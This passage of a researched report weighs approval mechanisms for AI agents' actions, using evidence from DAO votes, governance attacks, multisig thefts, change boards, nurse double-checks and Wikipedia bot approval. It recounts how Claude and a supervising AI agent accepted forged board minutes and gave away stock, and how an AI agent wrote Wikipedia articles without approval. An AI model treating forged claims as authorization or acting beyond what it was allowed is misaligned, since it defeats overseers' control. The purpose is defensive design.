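| DAO | Proposals created | Cancelled | Carried out | Carried out, excluding cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
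| Aave | 743 | 41 | 670 | 95% |
| Compound | 393 | 40 | 317 | 90% |
| Uniswap | 87 | 24 | 59 | 94% |
| ENS | 42 | not recorded | 38 | 90% |

A few of the others may still have been awaiting a decision. The votes are also lopsided. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that in a group of DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, an average of 96.8% of the voting power cast supported the proposal. In some of these DAOs, support was slightly lower for critical proposals than for routine ones, which may mean voters examine important matters more closely.

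A high approval rate does not prove that voters are careless. In the running example, if 1% of transfers are harmful, three independent reviewers under a 2-of-3 rule approve 96% of all transfers while stopping almost 90% of the harmful ones. A group that signs everything approves 100% of transfers and stops none of the harmful ones. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need to know which proposals were harmful, and voting records do not contain that information. DAO members also often discuss proposals in forums first, so many bad ideas never reach a vote.

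There is stronger evidence that voters follow the person who wrote the proposal. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. They compared options on the same kinds of ballot and estimated how much larger a share of the votes an option received if it had a certain feature:

| Feature of the option | Extra share of the vote |
|---|---|
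| The proposal's author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 points |
| It comes first in the list | 7.7 points |

Proposal authors often hold many tokens themselves. On proposals where both the author and others voted, removing the author's votes reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. The advantage was smaller where more was at stake, at 27 to 33 points in the largest financial DAOs.

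These are correlations, and proposal authors may propose what they know members want. But Snapshot normally shows the author's name, each vote and the running total while voting is open, which makes it easy to copy others. The same study cites research by Yaish and colleagues, who found that late voters are more likely to support the leading option. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, only Illuvium hides votes until voting closes.

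Voters may defer in the same way to an AI agent that writes a proposal and votes for it. An approval gate could reduce this risk by hiding all votes until voting closes and barring the agent from voting.

### Whether whales harm a DAO

Han, Lee and Li also asked whether concentrated voting power harms the services that DAOs run. In their model, a whale can gain privately from a proposal that hurts everyone else. The whale may need to buy more tokens to pass it, which pushes up their price. Those tokens then lose value when the service declines. A small holder would have to buy too many tokens to gain from such a proposal, and a holder who already owns nearly all of them would bear most of the loss. The danger is greatest when a whale is close to control but other people would bear much of the damage.

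To test this, they compared each DAO's voting concentration with the next week's growth in the value of the assets users had deposited. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration goes with weekly growth that is 3.9 percentage points lower. This figure holds only for a DAO that starts with almost no concentration. In their equation, the effect weakens as concentration rises, and for a DAO with average concentration the same increase goes with growth about 1.2 points lower. Above a concentration of 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, further increases go with faster growth.

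Slow growth might also cause concentration, for instance if small holders leave a failing service. The researchers therefore looked at 138 DAOs that gave away free tokens, which spread voting power more widely. They describe the results as similar, but in that version of the equation the harmful effect ends at a concentration of about 0.17, well below the sample's average of 0.32. This result is therefore weak evidence that whales harm a typical DAO.

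The link between concentration and slow growth was weaker in larger DAOs, where a large token holder has more to lose. Tokens that were hard to trade also seemed to help, because buying control costs more. An increase of one standard deviation in trading difficulty was associated with growth 2.4 points higher when the top three voters cast less than half of the votes, but the benefit disappeared when they cast more than half.

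Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that made voters lock their tokens than in others. Over a year, that advantage would give a DAO at least 17 times the deposits of a similar one without locking, which is implausibly large, so the estimate probably reflects a temporary surge or other changes made at the same time. In DAOs such as Curve and Balancer, locking may mainly benefit the intermediaries that collect the votes.

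Deposits and user numbers are only indirect measures of good decisions. A DAO can attract deposits for months and then lose everything through a careless approval, and a sensible decision to limit risk can reduce deposits.

### DAOs that have narrowed the vote

Many DAOs do not let token holders decide everything. In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only certain trusted people can start a vote. In the 24 that vote outside the blockchain, a trusted party must carry out the result, and someone can veto it. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO elect seven-member councils for six-month terms. Each council member has one vote, however many tokens their supporters own.

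Lido and Frax use optimistic voting for some or all decisions, which means a proposal passes unless enough people vote against it. This saves effort on routine matters, but it reverses the effect of low turnout. If a proposal needs "yes" votes from 4% of all tokens and only 3% take part, it fails, which may be a false block. If blocking it requires "no" votes from 4% of all tokens, it passes at the same turnout even when every voter opposes it, which may be a false approval. Optimistic voting is therefore a poor choice for an agent's consequential actions, unless someone has a duty to check each one.

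Pahari and colleagues note that only trusted people can start such votes, because an attacker could otherwise exhaust the members with harmful proposals they have to keep voting down. An agent that produces many proposals could do the same unintentionally.

All these changes give more power to particular people. A veto works only if its holder is paying attention, and a seven-member council is closer to a small approval group than to a token vote. These arrangements may still be an improvement, since it is easier to find out why a named council approved something than why thousands of token holders did.

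### How far this applies to AI agents

An organization that wants people to approve an agent's actions can give employees or members votes that they may not sell or transfer, instead of using tradable tokens. DxDao uses non-transferable tokens, and its largest voter has only about 5% of the voting power, according to Pahari and colleagues. The extreme concentration of voting power in other DAOs is therefore partly a result of selling votes and is not inevitable in large groups.

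DAO votes also differ in subject from the $2 million transfer. Of the 248 proposals that Born and colleagues sorted by subject, 28% adjusted risk settings, such as how much users may borrow, and 23% concerned which assets the service should accept. Many holders may reasonably leave such technical questions to specialists.

A DAO can respond quickly and sensibly to an emergency without high turnout if experts have done the analysis. MakerDAO did this when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It held about $3.1 billion in USDC, a digital currency whose issuer had reserves at the bank. MakerDAO's risk team proposed limits on its exposure, and the members approved them and put them into effect within 48 hours.

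The case for a token vote is much weaker if nobody has a duty to do that analysis. In a typical DAO, three voters could decide the transfer from the common fund. Three independent reviewers would catch more thefts than the treasurer would alone, but these voters can see one another's votes, and they have power because they own tokens or attract delegations. The DAO can always question its treasurer, but it may not know who these voters are.

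AI agents could also need approval for far more decisions than DAOs vote on. Aave had 743 proposals over about four and a half years, or roughly three a week, and most holders still leave the work to others. An agent that asked for approval of every payment could make that many requests in a day. A token vote is therefore practical for a few large actions at most, and even then a named person must read the proposal before the vote begins.

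## Votes that were bought, misled or forged

When few token holders vote, winning the vote may be easier for a thief than breaking into the account. Using an organization's own voting procedure to take its assets or take control of it is called a governance attack. Some attackers buy or borrow enough tokens to win. Others mislead honest voters into approving a proposal that does something other than what was described. An attacker can also show an AI agent a forged record of a vote that never took place.

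### When buying a vote pays

Buying a vote pays when

P − R < V,

where P is the price of enough tokens to win, R is what the attacker can resell them for afterwards, and V is the value that the vote controls. An attacker who might fail should multiply V by the chance of success.

Suppose the common fund's DAO has 10 million tokens and a quorum of 400,000 yes votes. If nobody else votes, an attacker needs 400,000 tokens to approve a $2 million transfer. The attack is profitable if those tokens cost less than $5 each, even if they are worthless afterwards. If nobody opposes the attacker, the DAO's tokens must be worth at least $50 million in total, or 25 times the sum at risk, to deter the purchase. If holders of a million tokens reliably vote against thefts, the attacker needs more than a million tokens, and the attack is profitable only if they cost less than about $2 each.

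### Term Finance: 91% of the votes for half an ether

Term Finance runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Depositors put ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) or the digital dollar USDC into vaults, which are pooled accounts whose funds are lent out by software. On 23 August 2026 an attacker emptied one ETH vault and took money from five USDC vaults. Term Labs, the company behind the service, confirmed a "governance exploit" but did not say how much was lost. The Block reported in *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) that two security firms put the loss at about $8.5 million.

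Depositors could vote only after exchanging their vault shares for a separate voting token, and almost nobody had done so. The security firm BlockSec reports in *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) that the attacker spent 0.5 ETH on shares of the ETH vault and exchanged them for 0.485 voting tokens. Only 0.535 such tokens existed, so the attacker held 90.66% of the votes.

Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, disputes that the attacker bought a majority, because the stake was only 0.017% of the vault's shares. Both percentages are correct, but 0.017% is the attacker's fraction of the deposits, while the larger figure is the attacker's fraction of the votes, which the software counted.

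The attacker also copied the wording of Term's routine proposals. Those proposals let the outside firms that manage the vaults change settings unless depositors objected, and carried the instruction to "vote YES to VETO" a change. But in the code that BlockSec analysed, yes votes counted towards carrying out the attacker's proposal, so a depositor who followed the instruction would have voted for the theft.

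The proposal was public for six days, and the address that would receive the money appeared in it six times. Depositors who read it still could not have voted it down. The software counted only voting tokens held when the proposal was created, so obtaining more afterwards would not have helped, and the other holders had less than 10% of the votes. Depositors could only withdraw their money and warn others to do the same.

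A delay of about seven days was supposed to follow the vote, but Sawinyh found that the first three of the proposal's 17 actions removed the delay and gave the attacker's software control over what came next. The remaining actions moved the money in the same transaction, 12 seconds after voting closed.

Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the price of the votes at about $951. BlockSec's figure of 0.5 ETH was worth about $1,190 on the day of the theft, and the votes in the USDC vaults cost a few dollars at most. If P is $1,200, R is zero and V is $8.46 million, the attacker gained about $7,000 for every dollar spent, and would have broken even on average with a 1 in 7,000 chance of success.

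Automatic votes for every depositor would not have solved the problem on their own. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, reports that a proposal needed the participation of 5% of all voting tokens. If every share in the ETH vault had carried a vote, an unopposed attacker would have needed to deposit about $370,000 to reach 5%. But the attacker would have recovered that deposit when emptying the vault.

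### Other bought votes

BonkDAO, which manages a fund for the cryptocurrency BONK, lost its treasury on 6 July 2026 to an attacker who bought votes to pass a proposal. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) puts the cost of the votes at about $4.4 million. According to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, the attacker bought 882.1 billion tokens, just above the quorum of 879.95 billion, and the proposal passed with three yes votes. The proposal transferred 4.43 trillion BONK, worth $20 million to $21 million, as soon as voting closed, because the DAO had set its timelock to zero seconds.

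About an hour later, the attacker began to resell the tokens. Rekt puts these sales at $5.3 million, more than the tokens had cost. That figure may be too high, since 882.1 billion BONK was worth $4.0 million to $4.2 million based on estimates of the treasury's value. Even at that price, reselling all the tokens would have recovered at least 90% of their cost.

A higher BONK price would not have protected the treasury. The treasury held about five times as many BONK as the quorum required, so at any price it was worth about five times as much as the votes needed to take it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) expected a treasury of a DAO's own tokens to be a less attractive target, because an attack should make the tokens' price collapse. The BonkDAO attacker still found buyers after the theft.

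The value at risk can also lie outside the treasury. In October 2026 an attacker won control of the lending service Hifi Finance with last-minute votes, created 25 million new governance tokens, and moved about $1 million of users' collateral. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* bases this account on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek. Data that Feichtinger and colleagues collected in March 2024 had already shown that three addresses each held more Hifi tokens than all the holders registered to vote combined, so any of the three could have taken over by registering. The same data put the treasury's value at close to zero, which made Hifi look like a poor target if users' collateral was overlooked.

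At YAM Finance, an attacker registered about 504,000 tokens to vote, enough to reach the quorum alone, and proposed to take control of the timelock. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) valued the threatened assets at about $337,000 on 2 September, while the attempt was still under way.

Two other cases from 2026 allow the same calculation as Term and BonkDAO. The Block mentions a March attack on the lending service Moonwell. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes how an attacker took over two financial services on the Neutron blockchain in September.

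| Target | Price of the votes | Value they controlled or threatened | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Finance | about $1,200 | $8.5 million | about $7,000 |
| Moonwell | $1,800 | $1.08 million | $600 |
| Neutron | $20,200 | $9.5 million | $470 |
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million | $4.50 |

Neutron had been in maintenance mode since June. A governance token's price depends largely on what buyers expect of the project, so it can fall almost to zero while the software still holds users' money. An organization that lets tradable votes control an AI agent would need to keep comparing the price of those votes with the value of what the agent controls, even after it has lost interest in the agent.

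### Borrowed votes and late votes

An attacker can win a vote with borrowed tokens. In April 2022 someone used a flash loan to take over Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a stable value. A flash loan needs no security because the software reverses the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, obtained a two-thirds majority, and used an emergency procedure to carry out the proposal at once. The damage came to about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million. The attacker recovered almost all the money spent on acquiring the votes, so they cost little more than the loan fee. Counting only tokens held before the transaction began would have prevented this attack, because the borrowed tokens would have carried no votes.

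Compound's Proposal 289, in July 2024, was meant to move 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a vault run by a group of token holders. The group presented it as an investment, but Pahari and colleagues call it an attack. They found that 29 addresses had acquired over 680,000 tokens in four months, including about 118,000 borrowed from Compound's own lending service. Members on the forum had suspected that the total was about 325,000.

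Two similar proposals had already failed, and opponents probably expected the third to fail too. Then 82% of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Its backers cancelled it before it took effect, after negotiating a plan to pay token holders part of Compound's income. Compound's voters were present, unlike Term's, but they misjudged how many votes the other side held and had no time to respond.

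### Votes for something else

The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, began with buying tokens. In May 2023, as Feichtinger and colleagues recount, the attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted, and the members approved it. But its program contained an extra instruction that let the attacker delete it and put in its place a program that allowed the attacker to withdraw the DAO's tokens. Fortune (2023) reported that more than $1 million was missing by the time the attacker proposed returning control to the members, who accepted by an overwhelming majority.

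Signatures tied to an exact action, such as those EP-QUORUM requires, may not prevent someone from changing what the action does after it is approved. If the signed action is "run the program at this address", it looks the same after someone replaces the program. The signature must also cover the program's code, and the software must check that the code matches what was signed immediately before running it.

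A proposal's description may be a lie. Beanstalk's attacker described the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. The security firm Halborn reports that a BonkDAO proposal promised to reward people who voted yes, while a hidden clause emptied the treasury. Adding voters does not help when they all rely on the same false description, but one person who compares the description with the code can expose the lie.

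A faulty display can mislead voters even when the proposal is honest. For almost four months in 2021, a bug in the voting website Tally turned some votes against proposals into votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug changed any result, but voters could not correct a vote once the blockchain had recorded it.

An attacker robbed Synthetify, a financial service on the Solana blockchain, through its DAO, which had been inactive for months. The attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the three largest holders and submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months in 2023 to check whether anybody was reading them. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid the theft in the next proposal.

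### An approval that never took place

In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a vending machine in its newsroom that was run by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had set it up as an experiment and invited the journalists to test it. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while a second AI agent acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep the business profitable. A reporter wrote fake minutes of a board meeting, which said that the directors had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the minutes and accepted them, and everything in the machine became free.

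The losses were small, but the same failure could defeat any approval gate. No board had voted, but the first agent treated a document about an approval as the approval itself, and the second agent, which supervised it, made the same mistake. Raising the approval threshold would not have helped, because a forger can claim any vote count.

The remedy is to leave this judgment to separate software that checks the approvers' signatures, as under EP-QUORUM, because claims in a document or message cannot change the result of that check. Rules about who may approve need the same protection, since the false minutes removed the supervisor's authority before changing the prices.

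### What a list of attacks leaves out

Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 attacks and other incidents. Attackers used control over tokens in 14, exploited people or the displays they relied on in nine, exploited faulty code in nine, and used bribery in four. Eight incidents combined several methods. Security audits would have missed many of the 28, because auditors look almost exclusively for faults in the code.

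Pahari and colleagues reclassified the same 28 incidents and judged that different voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. Six of the 16 involved bugs in the voting software, and in the other ten the attacker acquired tokens. Five of those ten attacks failed, and Pahari and colleagues report that in each of those five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out.

This is some evidence for vetoes, but there are only ten cases, and a party with the power to stop an attack did not necessarily use it. The finding also fits poorly with Indexed Finance, an investment service where two attempted attacks failed without a veto in November 2023, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

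The 50% success rate among these cases can't be generalized to all such attacks. Feichtinger and colleagues found the cases by searching papers, audits, news, blogs and social media and by asking experts. Large thefts usually attract more attention than bad proposals that members quietly vote down. If 90 more attempts had been voted down unnoticed, the failure rate would be 95% instead of 50%. Successful thefts that look like ordinary grants or consulting fees may also be missing, which would make the recorded failure rate too high.

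The reports also don't compare votes with a single reviewer. Nobody knows how many of these thefts a treasurer would have stopped, or how many treasurers stole from similar funds over the same period. The cases do show how particular safeguards fail, and one well-documented case can be enough for that. For example, Term's delay was useless regardless of how many attacks other DAOs defeat.

### Locks, delays and vetoes

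Making voters lock their tokens reduces R. A lock would have stopped BonkDAO's attacker from reselling within the hour, and a flash loan cannot work if the tokens must stay locked after the transaction ends. But even if the lock had made the tokens worthless, the attacker would have spent $4.4 million to take $20 million. Locking protects a fund only if the votes cost at least as much as the assets they control. Locking would have made no difference at Term, where the attacker had almost nothing to lose.

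A timelock delays the execution of an approved proposal. The Token of Power project had no timelock, which let an attacker propose, approve and carry out a theft of about $1.58 million in a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together, according to a TRM Labs analysis reported by Bitcoinist. Among the 48 large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, nine of those that vote on the blockchain have no delay before execution. The others that vote on the blockchain wait between one and three days.

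A delay only helps if someone is watching and acts before it ends. Term's delay was also weak because the vote could remove it. Changes to a timelock should have to wait out the existing delay, or voters should not be able to make them.

Some DAOs also guard against last-minute votes. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only opposing votes on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated Compound's Proposal 289. They found no such protection in the other 44 DAOs they studied.

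A veto gives one person or a small group the power to cancel a proposal. At Venus, another lending service, a majority of votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. Compound created a similar role after Proposal 289. At Yuan Finance, someone could have vetoed a malicious proposal but did not. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal after a vote.

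A veto holder resembles the treasurer in the baseline comparison, except that the treasurer reviews every large transfer, while the veto holder might review a proposal only when somebody raises an alarm. When a veto saves a fund that a majority voted to give away, the protection comes from the reviewer rather than the vote. However, a veto holder can also block good proposals, and a dishonest one can block every attempt to remove them from the role. An organization should therefore name the veto holder, require reasons for each veto, and state who must explain a failure to veto a harmful proposal.

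Attention matters even more under optimistic voting, where proposals pass by default. Term's depositors had grown used to such proposals from the vaults' managers, which helped the attacker disguise malicious ones. The later proposals for the USDC vaults were barely disguised, with three dots for titles and empty descriptions, yet nobody raised an alarm during the two days they were public. Silence on an AI agent's proposal could likewise mean that everyone agrees or that nobody looked.

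### Who noticed

Timely interventions usually depended on a few alert people. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that its monitoring system had found a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. According to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026), fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. The delay left time to stop it, but a company's security team had to step in to do so.

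After the vote at Neutron, the companies that operate the network paused it and then the larger Cosmos Hub network. They moved about 1.73 million units of Cosmos Hub's currency from the attacker's account to a multisig, an account that needs several keyholders to approve a transfer. White reports that the attacker still escaped with $1.8 million of the $9.5 million at stake. The rescue also stopped everyone else's transactions on Cosmos Hub, including legitimate ones, for about 24 hours.

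Indexed Finance is the best example of a crowd stopping an attack. On 16 November 2023 an attacker bought tokens within ten hours and proposed to take what remained in the DAO's accounts. Holders narrowly defeated the proposal after one of the founders, who had a reason to keep watch and a way to reach the others, publicly asked them to vote against it.

Six days later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the other holders. Before this attacker had any tokens, members had begun voting on a proposal to lock the money away forever. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions until the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members then voted to hand control of the money to a multisig run by former contributors.

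## The record of small groups of named approvers

The members of Indexed Finance eventually moved their money to a multisig, and many organizations start with one. A small group of named approvers has two advantages over a token vote. Nobody can buy most of its seats overnight, and everyone knows who should read each proposal. Neither advantage guarantees that the group will notice a harmful action. Cryptocurrency firms, software companies, hospitals and Wikipedia all use small groups or second checkers, and their records help show when another approver is useful.

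### Several signatures, one false display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept funds in an offline account that could pay out only after at least three employees had signed, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to an account for everyday business, but they had authorized the theft of $1.46 billion. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

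On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had broken into several signers' devices. A later account, Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, traces the theft to a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's multisig software and whose guide recommends human signatures for AI agents' transactions. The attackers had tricked the developer earlier that month, and they then altered the web page on which Bybit's signers viewed the transfer. They had to deceive one supplier instead of three employees, and a tenth signer looking at the same page would probably have approved the transfer too.

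Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in a similar way on 16 October 2024. Approval required three signatures from a pool of eleven people. Halborn reports that malware showed the signers legitimate transaction data while they approved something else. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*, the attack began five weeks earlier, when a developer received a message that seemed to come from a trusted former contractor.

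Radiant's signers seem to have been careful. OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* quotes a well-known developer who believed the signers had followed best practice, used different combinations of devices and software, and simulated every transaction before signing. Using different equipment makes errors less likely to coincide, but it protects little against an attacker who can reach all of it.

The most important comparable case of 2026 is the theft of $280 million to $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". According to BlockSec, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's Security Council to sign transactions in advance. The attacker could store these approvals because a Solana feature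 keeps signed transactions from expiring. On 1 April the attacker used them to take administrative control and remove withdrawal limits within minutes. If the approvals had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to deceive the signers and carry out the theft on the same day.

Radiant and Drift also had low thresholds for the size of their groups. With the error rates of the earlier example, and assuming that signers err independently, their rules would perform as follows:

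| Rule | Where it applied | Harmful actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | The treasurer | 20% | 10% |
| 2-of-5 | Drift | 26.3% | under 0.1% |
| 3-of-11 | Radiant before the theft | 38.3% | under 0.1% |
| 4-of-7 | Radiant after the theft | 3.3% | 0.3% |

Digital Money Box (2024) reports that after the theft, Radiant cut its group of signers to seven and required four signatures. The new rule protects much better against independent mistakes, but not against another false display that reaches every signer.

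Like the list of DAO attacks, these cases leave out the thefts that signers prevented, so they do not prove that multisigs are worse than one careful person. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* contrasts Drift with Resolv, a service that was attacked ten days earlier and had no multisig. The cases do show the limits of recording who signed. A company can find out which employees approved a transfer, but if the transfer looked honest on a page that somebody else had falsified, it is more useful to find out who was responsible for the page.

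### Software change boards

Many large companies require a committee called a change advisory board to approve significant changes to running software. The DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA) asked software professionals how their organizations approve changes and how well they deliver software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their organization required approval from such a board or from a senior manager. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were also associated with larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier because more can go wrong at once.

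These are correlations from a survey, and the causation may run the other way. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after their software has failed, so a company may have an approval board because it was already in trouble. DORA also grades performance partly by speed, so a slow approval process pushes a company towards the bottom group almost by definition. The finding on failed changes does not depend on speed, but a survey that finds no benefit does not show that there is none. DORA's data do not establish its conclusion that adding approvals will make things worse.

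The survey also did not compare groups with individuals. Its "external approval" category includes both committees and single senior managers, who are all removed from the work. DORA still recommends that a second person approve each change, but that this be a colleague on the same team who reads the change while it is being written or before it joins the main code, with automated tests to catch what people miss. Software can also enforce limits that no reviewer may waive, such as a cap on how much a change may add to computing costs.

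DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. DORA's newer reports bear on the question indirectly. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 professionals, linked AI use to faster delivery but also to less stable software. *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that testing and change approval must scale up as developers produce more code. A board that meets every two weeks can't do that. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate industry survey, likewise found no correlation between sending every change to a board and having fewer failures.

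Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that 98.4% of changes caused no incident, and that the firms' review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) notes that some boards did not reject a single major change all year. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a tendency to rubber-stamp. The FCA suggested that the boards may serve more to schedule changes so that they don't conflict than to check whether they are safe.

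As with DAO votes, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The law firm Pinsent Masons puts the incident rate for major changes at only 3.8%. The rate for emergency changes, which usually leave little time for review, was even lower, at 1.5%. The FCA thought that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency. If so, brief, close attention may prevent more incidents than review by a standing committee. But emergency changes may also be smaller and simpler than major ones.

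An AI model can now take the place of the colleague whom DORA recommends. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, now lets its AI model approve code changes as well as comment on them. If a company counts this as the second approval, one AI system can write a change and another can approve it without a human reading it.

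### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have studied second approvers more closely than anyone else has. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the answer and asks the second to confirm it.

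In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Nurses almost always did a double-check where the rules required one, but only about 1% of these checks were fully independent. Doses with a primed check, in which the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, had as many errors as doses one nurse checked alone, and the errors were just as serious. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. The study's direct observations are much stronger evidence than the forms the nurses signed, which would have shown near-perfect compliance.

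When nurses asked for a second check that no rule required, the doses had fewer and less serious errors. A nurse who asks for help with a puzzling dose gives the colleague a reason to look closely. But the study did not assign checks at random. Hospitals usually exempt less dangerous medicines from required checks, and the nurses who asked may already have been more careful, so some of the difference may have other causes.

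There is little wider research on double-checking. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found only 13 studies, ten observational and three randomized, including one randomized study in a simulated setting. According to a summary of the review by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety service, only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double-checking, and none found less harm to patients.

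A classic study did find fewer errors with two checkers than with one, at 2.12 per 1,000 medicines compared with 2.98, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. That is a 29% reduction, or one error avoided in about 1,160 doses. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours, though this estimate is rough because it combines one study's error rates with another's timings. The check would be worth the time for a drug that can kill in a small overdose, but not for a mild painkiller. The researchers who ran the classic study doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

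The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, disputes the more pessimistic reading. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, it accepts that good studies are lacking but defends independent checks, provided hospitals use them selectively. This objection has force because, if barely 1% of required checks are independent, most of the data come from primed checks and are weak evidence of what independent ones could achieve. But a hospital can't count on the benefits of independent checks if its staff almost never do them.

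*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, lists several reasons nurses skip the second check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and the belief that the check is unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing children's wards, calls the required second check "performative at best". It quotes a nurse who defends skipping a repeat check of an unchanged dose by saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose usually is still right, which is why the habit survives.

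In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff did not check thoroughly even in a staged test with planted errors. They handled a simulated dose of an opioid, a class of strong painkillers, and detected or avoided a median of six out of eight errors and hazards. But they performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check, which was meant to catch what they missed.

A person approving an AI agent's payments faces much the same conditions, with many similar requests and few bad ones. If the screen opens with the words "approved by the treasurer", they prime the approver to agree in every later check.

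### Wikipedia approves the task, not the edit

Wikipedia has used automated accounts, called bots, for most of its existence. They revert vandalism, repair links and update templates, often faster than a panel of editors could vote. On the English-language Wikipedia, the Bot Approvals Group decides which tasks bots may perform. Its members are experienced volunteer editors with technical knowledge, and other editors appoint them after a public discussion.

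A bot's operator files a public request that states what the bot will do, how often it will run and how many pages it will affect. Any editor can comment or object. If the task seems useful and has enough support, a member of the group allows a trial, often of a few dozen edits. The operator posts the results, people look for mistakes, and a member approves the task, refuses it or asks for another trial. One member's decision is usually enough, so the group is more like a pool of individual reviewers than a voting committee. Approval covers only the task in the request, so the operator needs new approval before giving the bot different work.

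Unlike multisig signers and most nurses, reviewers of a trial can judge what the bot actually did instead of what somebody said it would do. A trial can still miss rare errors. If a bot damages one page in 100, a trial of 50 edits will show no damage about 60% of the time. Wikipedia can accept that risk because any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves and editors can undo nearly every edit, whereas a bank transfer to a thief can't be undone.

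Responsibility is also clear, at least within Wikipedia. The operator answers for the bot's edits, must respond to complaints, and can lose permission to run the bot. The reviewer's name stays on the public request, but the operator is still responsible for fixing any damage.

The public archive of requests does not show how many harmful tasks the group stopped that a single administrator would have allowed. Research on bots that undo each other's work offers an indirect measure of the results. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots on the English Wikipedia reverted one another an average of 105 times each over ten years, and interpreted this as conflict. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the data the same year and concluded that the great majority of these reverts were routine maintenance, such as two bots updating the same link as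 pages moved. This suggests that approved bots seldom conflict, but it does not prove that the approval process is the reason, since there is no comparable Wikipedia without one.

This system does not suit AI agents well. An agent that decides for itself which articles to write has no fixed task to approve, unlike a link-repairing bot, whose operator can describe exactly what it will do. Fifty good edits by such an agent are also weaker evidence that its next edit will be good. In March 2026 editors blocked an AI agent that had been writing articles without bot approval. The same month, the English Wikipedia barred people from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for translation and light copy-editing. So a community with two decades of experience in approving automated accounts responded to open-ended AI writing mainly with a general rule.

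### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

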